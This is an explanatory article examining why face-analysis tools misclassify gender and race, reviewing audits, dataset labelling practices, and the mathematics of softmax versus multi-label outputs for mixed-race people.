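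As of 2026, some freely available classifiers still have very high error rates on Black women, while at least one does well on the same pictures. We can't infer from these results how Amazon's current tool performs, or how often vision-language models (AI models that can describe pictures in sentences) get a woman's gender wrong. Estimating those error rates would take new tests on photographs of real people.

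### Unbalanced training data

The most common explanation for the errors is that developers trained the tools on too few images of dark-skinned women. The popular celebrity datasets had this flaw, and the tools improved after companies promised more diverse data.

But the companies changed other things at the same time. IBM told MIT News that its new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and "a different underlying neural network". Either change could have caused the improvement.

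Balakrishnan and colleagues came closer to a proper test by training the same kind of network, a ResNet-50, once on the celebrity dataset CelebA and once on FairFace, which has a more even racial mix. They tested both versions on a replica of the parliamentarians benchmark. Like the commercial tools, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, so a more balanced dataset was evidently not enough to solve the problem.

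This seems to conflict with the FairFace classifier's good results on generated faces. But the pictures were very different, and the two FairFace networks may have differed in design and training. CelebA and FairFace also differ in much more than their racial mix. A better-controlled experiment would train the same network design several times, on the same number of pictures from the same source, and vary only the share of dark-skinned women.

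### Skin colour and photographic exposure

*Gender Shades* sorted people by skin type, but the parliamentarians in its dataset also differed in other ways that could have caused the errors. Most of the darker-skinned people were of African descent, and they may have had different hairstyles, facial features, clothes and make-up from the Scandinavians.

Muthukumar and colleagues separated skin colour from other facial features by changing it digitally. They split each pixel's colour into brightness and two components that describe its hue. Skin hue varied little across the portraits, and almost all the difference between light and dark skin was in brightness. Their program therefore brightened or darkened all the skin pixels in a portrait by the same amount, leaving the shape of the face and the hair unchanged. A second, slower method called optimal transport produced more natural-looking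 results. It adjusted the skin pixels so that their spread of brightness values matched that of another person's skin.

IBM's tool gave each version of a photo a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When the researchers lightened the skin in photos of darker-skinned women, 86.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1 with the simple method, and 76.6% with optimal transport. Darkening the skin in photos of lighter-skinned women had even less effect. Of these 296 women, the tool reclassified none as male with the simple method and two with optimal transport.

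Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type has a "minimal effect" on the labels. This is true of the average woman in the set, but it somewhat understates one of their results. The tool labelled 33 of the 212 darker-skinned women "male", and lightening their skin with optimal transport corrected nine of those errors, more than a quarter. The simple method corrected five. Optimal transport also moved the average score slightly towards "female", by an amount that chance alone would rarely produce.

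Balakrishnan and colleagues also changed one attribute at a time, but in artificial faces. They asked people to rate generated faces for skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes, then used the ratings to work out how to adjust the generator's inputs to change one attribute while keeping the others as constant as possible. This let them produce grids of 25 faces in which, for instance, skin gets darker from row to row and hair gets longer from column to column. Human observers labelled each face, and the researchers compared these labels with those of their two classifiers. Gender, age, hair length and facial hair affected the error rate, but skin tone did not.

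Two studies using quite different methods thus found that skin colour plays at most a small part. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their own networks, not commercial products, and their generator had learned mostly from white faces. The first study's researchers worked at IBM and the second's at Amazon Web Services, and both companies had an interest in the answer. Both teams did describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

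The camera may also contribute to these errors. Default settings often suit lighter skin better, so a dark face may come out underexposed and lose detail. Neither experiment tests this, because brightening a finished picture cannot restore detail the camera failed to record. A direct test would be to photograph the same people at several exposures and compare the labels. Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure was not a major problem for the parliamentarians. The South African portraits had even lighting, and by 2018 Microsoft's tool could classify nearly everyone from the same files.

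In less controlled pictures, shadows and pigmentation may matter more. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) tested a classifier that detects facial hair. It classified 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men correctly, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven Black men. It also detected facial hair on a number of Black women. The paper suggests that the software can mistake small shadows or variations in skin pigmentation for stubble. The same mistake could make a gender classifier more likely to label a woman as male, though the study did not test this.

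### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women whom IBM's tool labelled "male" had short hair. They then sorted all the women in their set by hair length.

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Gender right, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Gender right, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair made errors more likely for both lighter- and darker-skinned women, and it was more common among darker-skinned women. But even among women with the same hair length, the tool did worse on those with darker skin.

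The table allows a rough estimate of how much hair length contributes to the accuracy gap. Its figures imply an average accuracy of 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, as the lighter-skinned women did, the tool would have been right for 0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84% of them. Hair length would then account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points between the groups. The estimate is rough because the paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives the tool's overall accuracy for the two groups as 82.5% and 98.5%.

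It's hard to change only the hair in a real photograph, so the researchers removed it by cropping the pictures to the face, then trained two new classifiers on the cropped pictures. One was right for about 80% of lighter-skinned women but only 66% of darker-skinned women. The other was right for more than 95% of lighter-skinned women and about 80% of darker-skinned women. The gap can therefore arise without any information about hair.

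Muthukumar and colleagues conclude from the cropped images that hair length is not the cause of the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair length on artificial faces and found that it does affect errors. These results are compatible, because a classifier may misclassify a woman for her short hair when it is visible and for other reasons when it is cropped out. Cropping shows only that hair can't explain all the errors.

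The two teams even disagree about how many women in the parliaments had short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none of the light-skinned women did, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%. They must have drawn the line between short and long in different places. But both teams found that short hair was more common among the dark-skinned women, so any audit that doesn't separate hair length from skin tone will mix up their effects. A later research review in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) lists hairstyle as one of the main issues in both gender classification and face recognition.

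### Facial structure, make-up and attractiveness

With skin colour and hair length mostly ruled out, Muthukumar and colleagues examined facial features. They trained a small network on CelebA and searched for parts of each picture that were sufficient for the network's answer. The lips, eyes and cheeks were often sufficient for the answer "female", and lip and eye make-up counted strongly towards it. The researchers suggest that the errors arise because the structure of these features differs between ethnic groups.

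This is the least secure of their conclusions. The technique shows which parts of a picture a network relies on, but the researchers did not test the effect of changing only the shape of someone's lips or cheeks. They also did not look inside IBM's tool, which outsiders can use but not inspect. Make-up, rather than facial structure, could explain the finding about lips and eyes. A network trained on actresses in lipstick may learn to associate lipstick with women and then misclassify a female politician who wears none as male.

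Attractiveness also seems to affect whether women are classified correctly. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) used an image generator to produce faces of women and men with traits such as "attractive", "happy" or "intelligent", then ran the same three open classifiers on them. InsightFace correctly classified 94.6% of the attractive women, and its accuracy stayed above 76% for the other positive traits. The traits affected results for women more than for men. The authors call these findings preliminary and say the causes need more research.

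These experiments changed one word in the request to the generator, but one word can change several things in the image. A generator given the word "attractive" may add make-up, lengthen the hair, make the woman look ten years younger and improve the lighting. Any of these changes could help the classifier. To isolate the effect of make-up, researchers could photograph the same women with and without it under the same light.

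In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) ran six commercial image taggers on photographs of 597 people, nearly identical in style and with everyone in the same grey T-shirt. They print the tags for an Asian, a Black and a white woman as examples. Microsoft's tagger returned both "man" and "necktie" for all three, though none wore a tie. It may have learned to associate the two words. Three examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but these did not depend on dark skin, unusual clothes or a bad photograph.

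### Trans and non-binary people

All the audits described so far treated perceived gender as the correct answer. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman and colleagues used self-described gender instead. They collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven hashtags people used to describe their own gender, and ran them through tools from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the tools were right for 98.3% of the pictures tagged as women and 97.6% of those tagged as men. They did worse on trans people, and labelled trans men "female" up to 38% of the time. They misclassified every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person.

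The last result was inevitable because the tools had no category for these people, and more training data won't change that. Three of the seven hashtags were for such people, so even a perfect two-way classifier would have mislabelled 43% of the pictures. Amazon's tool had the same limit when Jezebel tested it on photographs of non-binary people, and it misgendered all of them.

The errors on trans men are different because the correct label, "male", was available. They depend on what the tools had learned about how men look, and better training could reduce them. Whether they are counted as errors depends on the reference label. If strangers take a trans man for a woman, the annotators of the parliamentarians benchmark might also have labelled him "female", and the benchmark would then have counted "female" as the correct answer.

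AWS could fairly answer the charge of poor accuracy by saying that its labels describe only appearance, but the person still receives a label they reject. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) stresses that gender is a matter of self-identification and criticises technical fixes for ignoring the relationship between the classifier and the person it classifies. Adding a third category would not solve this, because the tool would still have to classify people from a photograph, and non-binary people do not share a look that a network could learn.

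## What would make a race label correct

Most people's stated gender matches their official documents and what strangers perceive, so auditors can usually tell when a tool has got it wrong. The possible standards for race are what the person says, what observers say and where the person's ancestors lived, and these conflict far more often. Most face datasets use observers' labels, which differ somewhat from one dataset to the next. For some purposes, though, observers' judgments are the right standard.

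### Three standards and three hard faces

The three people in this example are invented. Hana is an Ethiopian from Addis Ababa. Temsu comes from Nagaland, in India's far northeast. Diego is a light-skinned American whose grandparents came from Colombia.

| | Own answer | Observers' likely answer | Ancestors' home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | "Ethiopian"; on a US form, probably "Black" | Black, but with some disagreement | East Africa |
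| Temsu | "Naga" or "Indian" | East Asian | India |
| Diego | "Hispanic", "white" or both | White, Latino or Middle Eastern | Spain and the Americas |

How people report their race depends on how they are asked. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the identity people describe in their own words from the box they tick on a form. Officials choose those boxes and sometimes change them. The US government's 1977 standard listed Hispanics as one of five groups, alongside Black and white people. A 1997 revision made "Hispanic" an ethnicity, separate from race, and a 2024 revision returned to a single question covering both. People's answers can also change while the categories stay the same. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research in which people who rose in social position sometimes moved to a lighter racial category,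 while people who lost a job or went to prison sometimes moved to a darker one.

A label based on ancestry may not match what people expect from a face, although ancestry sounds more objective. Temsu's ancestry would clearly make the label "Indian" or "South Asian". But Khan and Fu (2021) point out in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that many people in northeast India have features more common in East Asia, and most users of a dataset would not expect to find such faces under "Indian". They add that India's borders come from the political partition of a colonial empire. Widening the category to all of South Asia doesn't solve the problem, because similar-looking people also live on both sides of that longer border. Diego has ancestry from at least two continents, so ancestry doesn't give him a single label.

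A photograph is also a poor guide to where someone's family comes from. In *Are you from North or South India?*, Katti and Arun (2017) asked 129 people to sort Indian faces into northern and southern. The researchers had reasonably good evidence of the right answers, because some of the people pictured had stated their own and their parents' home states, and the rest had names typical of one region. Katti and Arun also left out states with a distinctive identity, such as Assam in the northeast. Even so, participants were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

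Both halves of the participants tended to judge the same faces well, and participants consistently assigned some faces to the wrong region. Observers can therefore agree on a person's origin and still be wrong.

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that race is a social fact about someone's place in society, not an inherent property of the person. People assign it based on bodily features, social class, presumed ancestry and state policy, all of which vary with time and place. Racial statistics therefore have no stable "ground truth", the engineers' term for reference labels. If that is right, a race label can be correct only as a report of how certain observers see someone, and different observers may make different labels correct. Khan and Fu note that a person who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil.

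### How datasets settle the matter

Few dataset creators explain their choice of race categories, though they often document lighting, image quality and camera angles at length. Of the 15 databases in which Scheuerman and colleagues found a race label for every image, only three gave a source for how the categories were defined. At least two of those three, including the parliamentarians benchmark from *Gender Shades*, used skin colour or facial measurements instead of conventional races. The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity collection that is no longer available, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as "all the major races in the world".

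MORPH's creators, who collected photographs from public records, did explain how they handled conflicting race labels. They found 33 people whose recorded race varied from picture to picture. For some, they used the race that appeared on at least half of the pictures, and for others, the race the team broadly agreed on after looking at the pictures. When neither method worked, as with some mixed-race people, they changed the label on every picture to "Other". The cleaned-up labels don't show that the original ones disagreed.

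Fairness researchers have no common standard either. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports 14 racial classification schemes in papers on algorithmic fairness. The most common, used in 11 papers, divides people into white and Black. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues criticise such schemes in *Position* (2025) as centred on the United States and hard to apply elsewhere, particularly in Europe, where race categories are not commonly used.

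FairFace is better documented than most datasets, so readers can trace how a face gets its label. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with US Census categories: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They split off Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because these "look clearly distinct". They then dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples. The seven remaining groups include no correct label for a Native American face.

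Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by culture, and they note that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. But they also treat Latino as a race that annotators can judge from the face. A Peruvian with Japanese grandparents would therefore probably be labeled East Asian, and Diego would be labeled Latino only if he looked Latino to the annotators. Because the category covers a certain appearance, its share of the dataset is a poor measure of how many of the people pictured have roots in Latin America.

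Kärkkäinen and Joo got pictures from a large public collection from the photo site Flickr. They began with 7,125 randomly chosen faces and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped taking them from the US and Europe once they had enough white faces.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged the race of each face. If at least two chose the same race, the researchers treated it as the ground truth. If all three chose different races, three new workers judged the face, and if they didn't agree either, the researchers discarded the picture.

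Suppose that 40% of workers would call Diego's face Latino, 30% Middle Eastern and 30% white (these numbers are invented). The chance that at least two of three workers say "Latino" is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

If 40% of workers would label a face "Latino", 30% "Middle Eastern" and 30% "White", the chance that three workers all choose different labels is 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 22%. Otherwise, the label chosen by at least two of them is kept. If a second round with three new workers follows the same rule, the face has a 43% chance of ending up as "Latino", a 26% chance each of "Middle Eastern" and "White", and a 5% chance of being dropped from the dataset. Chance largely decides which label becomes the ground truth, and most workers would disagree with even the most likely one. The rule also discards the most ambiguous faces most often, which makes the categories look clearer than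 they are.

Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered the resulting labels noisy. They trained a model on them, ran it on the whole dataset, and checked by hand every face whose label differed from the model's prediction. This works well for finding slips, such as a worker clicking the wrong button. It is much less likely to reveal a mistake that most annotators share, because the model will have learned the same mistake.

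*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested how repeatable FairFace's labels are by having new workers label 1,000 of its faces as Black, white, neither or "cannot determine". Overall, the new answers agreed with FairFace's labels 76% of the time, with the least confusion between Black and white. But five of FairFace's seven groups are neither Black nor white, so if the groups were equally large, a worker who always answered "neither" would agree with about 71% of the labels.

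### Four datasets with the same four categories

Khan and Fu tested whether "Black", "White", "Asian" and "South Asian" mean the same thing in different datasets. They used FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, which researchers use to study fairness. Instead of recruiting annotators, they trained a separate network on each dataset, assuming it would learn the rules behind the labels. They gave all four networks the same design and aligned every face so that the eyes were in the same position. They also merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups to match the other datasets.

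The networks had a good deal in common. Each gave the expected label to between 81% and 93% of unseen faces from its own dataset, and to between 72% and 81% of faces from the other three, on average. Khan and Fu then ran all four networks on the same faces and measured how often their answers matched, using a statistic with the name Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of answers that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If 85% of pairs match and 25% would match by chance, κ is 0.8.

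| Category | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces | Average κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

Agreement was highest on Black faces and lowest on white ones. In every category, agreement was lowest for the FairFace pictures, perhaps because they are ordinary Flickr photographs, which show a wider range of people.

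BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person. The networks disagreed on many pictures of some people and almost none of others. Bad photographs don't explain this pattern, because odd lighting or poses would have given most people a few disputed pictures each.

That leaves two explanations. A network's training data may have contained no similar face, leaving its label close to random, or the annotators of different datasets may have labelled similar faces differently. To distinguish between these, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, keeping all pictures of the same person in one part, and trained a new network on each. They then compared how the three networks from each dataset labelled faces from the other datasets.

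| Source of the test faces | κ, four networks from different datasets | κ, three networks from one dataset (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | 0.716 | +6% |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.596 | +9% |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.776 | +9% |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.746 | +3% |

The new networks disagreed less than the original four, even though they had trained on different faces from one another and on only a third as many. They should have disagreed more if unfamiliar faces were the main problem. One thing they shared was labels from the same annotation process. Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset encodes its own rules for assigning race, and that these rules are simple enough for a network to learn from a third of the pictures.

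The differences are small, partly because of LAOFIW. The three networks trained on it agreed less with one another than the original four did, on every set of test faces. LAOFIW has fewer than 10,000 pictures, so a third of it may not have been enough to train a network. Without these three networks, the advantage of a shared dataset rises to between 9% and 19%.

A more serious problem is that the three parts of a dataset share a source as well as annotators, and networks that have all trained on celebrities may make the same mistakes on Flickr pictures. A better test would have one group of annotators relabel all four datasets, then train the networks again. If the gap disappeared, the labels would have caused it. Until someone does this, Khan and Fu's phrase "a substantially unique racial system" seems too strong. Their results fit datasets that share most of their rules, with marginal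 differences.

In their last experiment, they looked at who falls at the edges of the racial categories. They collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups, using pictures of public figures, festivals and people photographed by travellers, and ran the original four networks on them.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, κ = 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
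| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

If two of the networks would agree by chance one time in four, they would give an Ethiopian like Hana the same label about two thirds of the time, and a Balochi person the same label about half the time. The samples are small, and Khan and Fu chose the pictures by hand, so the exact figures may not mean much. But in every region, the networks labelled one group far more consistently than the other.

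Khan and Fu suggest that the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people, possibly because many pictures come from the United States, where most people of African descent have roots in West or Central Africa. Annotators may agree so often on which faces are Black mainly because they rarely see someone like Hana. If so, a tool could score very well on the Black faces in all four datasets and still do badly in Addis Ababa.

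### When observers can't tell

Researchers sometimes merge unreliable categories. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used the FairFace classifier to estimate the race of 56,000 AI-generated faces. A check on real photographs had shown that the classifier was much less accurate for Latino and Indian faces than for the other groups. They therefore combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into a single category, "Others".

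Wei and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Each of 19 raters saw 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races, and gave their first impression of each face's race. They chose the expected label for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. But they called Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and called Latino faces "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" about equally often. The researchers conclude that without reliable human labels for these groups, nobody can validate a classifier meant to distinguish them.

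However, as in the earlier tests on generated faces, the expected label came only from the prompt. Wei and colleagues noticed that at least two of their eight generators drew "Indian" faces that closely resembled the "Latino" ones, so a rater who called such a face Latino may have described it accurately. The researchers also recruited only a few raters, through personal contacts, and people from Mumbai or Beirut might have done better. The test supports the merger for these generated faces, but it is weak evidence about photographs of real people. It also had no category for people of mixed ancestry, who are probably the hardest to place.

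Merging groups can hide an imbalance, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A generator that produced many Latino faces and no Indian ones could look balanced, because both count as "Others". Kärkkäinen and Joo had kept such groups separate for this reason. They accepted that Middle Eastern faces can resemble white ones but argued that leaving such a large group out of datasets is a form of discrimination.

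### When ascribed race is the right standard

The best argument for using observers' labels is that discrimination depends on how other people see someone. A guard who follows a shopper around a store doesn't know which box she ticks on the census or where her grandparents were born. If strangers in Delhi take Temsu for Chinese and treat him badly because of it, a study that records him only as Indian will miss the reason. Hanna and colleagues make this point as part of a broader one, which is that researchers should choose the measure of race that fits the outcome they are studying. They adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, part of which looks like this:

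| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question to the person | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Form with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | Observer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | Observer's judgement after contact | Discrimination at work and in housing |
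| Reflected race | Asking what race others take the person to be | Perceived discrimination |

Annotators who see a cropped photograph can give only a first impression. Their labels suit a study of whether guards more often stop people who look Black, or how often such people appear in advertisements. They suit a study of landlords less well, since a landlord may take Diego for white until he hears Diego's surname. They are the wrong measure for health statistics or for determining Diego's race.

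The observers should also resemble the people whose behaviour is being studied. If FairFace's annotators see race much as American shop guards do, their labels may work well for a study of American shops. They would work poorly for a study of how police in Ethiopia treat different ethnic groups, because an American might simply call most members of those groups Black.

In audits of face-analysis tools, ascribed race can show which groups the tools get wrong most often. If a tool returns "male" more often for women whom others see as Black than for other women, that is a disparity, whatever its cause. To find the cause, auditors also need to record physical features such as skin colour and hair. Hanna and colleagues support this use of physical features but warn against equating them with race.

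The choice of standard can affect how a finding of bias is interpreted. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica took the defendants' races from the records of a Florida sheriff's office. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the reporters how the office had determined race, and he didn't know. Police records may rely on the person's own answer, other state records or an officer's impression, and the same person's recorded race can change from one record to the next. So it is unclear whether the reported disparity affected people who called themselves Black or people whom officers saw as Black.

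## Why one race label cannot describe a mixed-race person

Observers disagree about which category fits an Ethiopian or a Balochi face. For a mixed-race person, two categories may fit at once. Naomi, an invented American, has a Black mother and a white father and ticks both boxes on forms. A tool that has to choose between "Black" and "White" cannot return her answer, however sharp the photograph. The argument against such tools has three steps:

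1. Some people belong to more than one of a tool's race categories.
2. Single-label classification, in which each face gets exactly one of several mutually exclusive categories, allows only one.
3. For these people, every available answer therefore leaves out something true.

### Testing the premises

Many people in the US report more than one race. According to Axios' *America's hidden race data* (2026), the census counted 33.8 million people of two or more races in 2020, up from 9 million in 2010. Much of the increase probably came from changes in how the Census Bureau asked the question and processed the answers, but even the 2010 figure is large.

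The first step would fail in a society whose rules give everyone exactly one race. The American "one-drop rule" did this by counting anyone with known Black ancestry as Black. It is an example of hypodescent, the practice of assigning a mixed-race person to the lower-status group among their ancestries. Under that rule, Naomi would be only Black, and a single label would fully describe her race. But Americans have been able to tick several races on the census since 2000, so a developer can't assume the old rule applies.

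The second step is true by definition, but developers could try to get around it in two ways. They could add a "mixed" category, which would be accurate for Naomi but would not show which groups she belongs to. Or they could publish the confidence scores for all the categories, so customers can see that two are high. The scores don't solve the problem either, but explaining why takes some arithmetic.

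Each answer is incomplete, though "Black" is true of Naomi. The omission matters because a race classifier is supposed to distinguish Black people from white people, whereas nobody expects the label "dog" to give the breed. The classifier gives most people a whole answer on this point but gives Naomi only half of one. A customer who counts the labels and treats the categories as mutually exclusive will also turn the omission into an error by counting her as not white.

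Khan and Fu reach the same conclusion and add that a longer list of categories would not help. This is slightly overstated, because a list could include every combination as its own category, though this has serious drawbacks.

### Why the scores cannot separate mixture from doubt

Suppose a network gives Naomi's photograph raw scores of 1.2 for "Black", 1.1 for "White" and −1 for "Asian". The exponentials are 3.32, 3.00 and 0.37, which add up to 6.69. Dividing each by the total gives softmax outputs of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the tool prints "Black". If slightly different lighting raised the "White" score from 1.1 to 1.3, the outputs would be 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the tool would print "White".

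A customer who sees all three outputs can't safely conclude from them that Naomi is about half Black and half white. Suppose Martin, whose known ancestors were all West African, uploads a blurred and overexposed picture that shows he probably isn't Asian but little else. The network could easily give him the same raw scores as Naomi, 1.2, 1.1 and −1, and therefore the same outputs. Two labels are true of Naomi, while only one is true of Martin and the network can't determine which, but no software that receives only these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

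Softmax also makes true labels compete during training. If the dataset records Naomi as "Black", the training program adjusts each raw score according to the output minus the target, where the target is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others:

- Black: 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, so the program raises this score.
- White: 0.45 − 0 = 0.45, so the program lowers this score.
- Asian: 0.05 − 0 = 0.05, so the program lowers this score slightly.

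The program therefore pushes "White" down nine times as hard as "Asian", although "White" is true of her and "Asian" is not. Software that finds objects in pictures has the same problem when two labels fit one object. *Large-Scale Object Detection in the Wild from Imbalanced Multi-Labels* (2020) proposes a modified softmax that stops an object's correct labels from suppressing each other.

### What a network learns from single labels

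Race labels work like the gender labels in the earlier example, where the network's best output matched the labellers' split. A short derivation shows why. Suppose that a share q of annotators would label faces like Naomi's "Black" and the rest would label them "White". If the network's outputs are p and 1 − p, its average penalty on these faces is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. Any other output gives a higher average penalty. The same holds for more than two categories. Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave simple proofs of this property in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. Real networks have the property only approximately.

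The formula does not take Naomi's parents into account. If 80% of annotators would call her Black, the ideal output for her is 0.80. Her brother has the same parents, but if his skin is lighter and only 40% of annotators would call him Black, his ideal output is 0.40.

Most datasets keep only the label with the most votes, which hides how the annotators split. If 70% of annotators would call a face Black and the rest would call it white, a majority of three annotators will choose "Black" 78% of the time. With a hundred annotators, the majority will almost always choose "Black", so the network learns to give that label a probability of nearly 1. Adding annotators therefore raises the tool's confidence score, even though 30% of them would still call the face white.

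*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on artificial data. For one cluster of points, 70% of annotators would have chosen one class and 30% another, but the researchers trained a network on the majority label alone. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. The gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but grew from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' split. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought the correction had made the scores more trustworthy.

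Developers can instead train on all the votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) did this with two collections of texts and one of object pictures. By a standard measure, the distance between the network's outputs and the annotators' votes fell by 32% on average, with no loss of accuracy. The method would probably bring scores for faces closer to the annotators' votes too, but it would not distinguish Naomi from Martin, because an annotator who thinks Naomi is both Black and white still has to pick one, and that vote looks the same as a guess from someone who can't tell.

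Some researchers nevertheless treat the scores as degrees of membership. In *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) use a classifier's output to answer the question "How Asian is my Asian sample?" They used these scores to choose which people to remove from the training data of a face-recognition system. After they removed 3,500 of 28,000 people, accuracy varied less between ethnic groups than after random removal. But they concede that a high score for "Caucasian" means only that the classifier easily places the picture in that group. Their method also removes the lowest-scoring people within a group first. They say these include people who could belong to more than one group, so a dataset balanced this way may lose many of its mixed-race faces.

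### Separate yes/no outputs

In multi-label classification, the network answers yes or no for each category separately, so a face can have several labels. Each raw score z goes through its own function,

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

which doesn't depend on the other scores. Raw scores of 1.2, 1.1 and −1 become 0.77, 0.75 and 0.27. They add up to 1.79, which is no problem because they answer three different questions. If the tool prints every label with an output above 0.5, Naomi gets both "Black" and "White".

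A network trained this way would produce different raw scores and could distinguish cases that softmax cannot. This table's outputs for separate questions are invented.

| Picture | Softmax (Black, White, Asian) | Separate outputs (Black, White, Asian) |
|---|---|---|
| Naomi, clear photograph | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.02 |
| Martin, blurred photograph | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 |

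Object detectors have used this technique since at least 2018, when *YOLOv3* replaced softmax with a separate output for each label because labels such as "Woman" and "Person" often apply to the same box.

However, separate outputs help only if the training labels allow more than one answer. If each annotator must choose a single race, the best output for each question is still the share of annotators who chose that label. Naomi's outputs would then be 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 again.

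### Five ways to fit mixed-race people into a scheme

Doh and colleagues distinguish five ways of handling mixed-race people in a list of race categories. In *Faces in the Machine*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Doh notes that machine-learning researchers use three of them and have not pursued the other two.

| Scheme | Naomi's label | What it loses | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One race for each person | "Black" or "White" | One of her two answers | Yes |
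| One "mixed" class | "Mixed" | Which groups she belongs to | Yes |
| "Other" | "Other" | Which groups, and that she is mixed at all | Yes |
| A class for every combination | "Black/White" | The link to "Black" and to "White" | No |
| Several labels per person | "Black" and "White" | Simple, non-overlapping groups | No |

Work on face images most often gives each person one race label, as FairFace does. This keeps the mathematics simple and the number of groups small, but a person with a Japanese mother and a white father has to go into one group or the other.

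Adding a single "mixed" class at least acknowledges mixed-race people. Researchers often use one with US survey data, where the category is "two or more races". But it groups people who may have little in common, such as someone with Asian and white parents and someone with Black and Hispanic parents. Axios reports that multiracial Americans with Black ancestry experience more discrimination than other multiracial people, a difference that a combined figure doesn't show. The class is also hard to predict from a face, because its members don't share a distinctive look. Doh compared photographs of people who described themselves as mixed-race with photographs of other groups, and found that the mixed-race faces overlapped considerably with the rest.

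The label "Other" has the same defects, and it also can't be used to count mixed-race people. In a scheme with only "Black", "White" and "Asian", it would cover Naomi, a Native American with no other ancestry, and anyone else the designers had not thought of.

Making every combination of races its own class keeps all the information, but the number of classes grows quickly. Each of k categories either applies to a person or does not, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 classes, excluding the case in which none applies. FairFace's seven categories would become 127 classes, of which 120 are combinations. The six broad race categories in the US census would become 63 classes, of which 57 are combinations, the same number that Axios reports for the census.

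Most of these classes would be nearly empty. In 2020, 10.2% of census respondents reported more than one race. A dataset of 100,000 faces with the same share would have 10,200 mixed-race people, an average of 85 for each of the 120 combinations. Most of them would fall into a few combinations, leaving others with one or two faces or none. Allowing at most two races per person would cut the total to 28 classes but exclude people with more than two.

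Doh adds that the classes would be unrelated, so "Black/White" would be as different from "Black" as "Asian" is. If a network labeled Naomi "Black", training would score the label as completely wrong even though it is half right, and her face wouldn't count as an example of either the "Black" or the "White" class.

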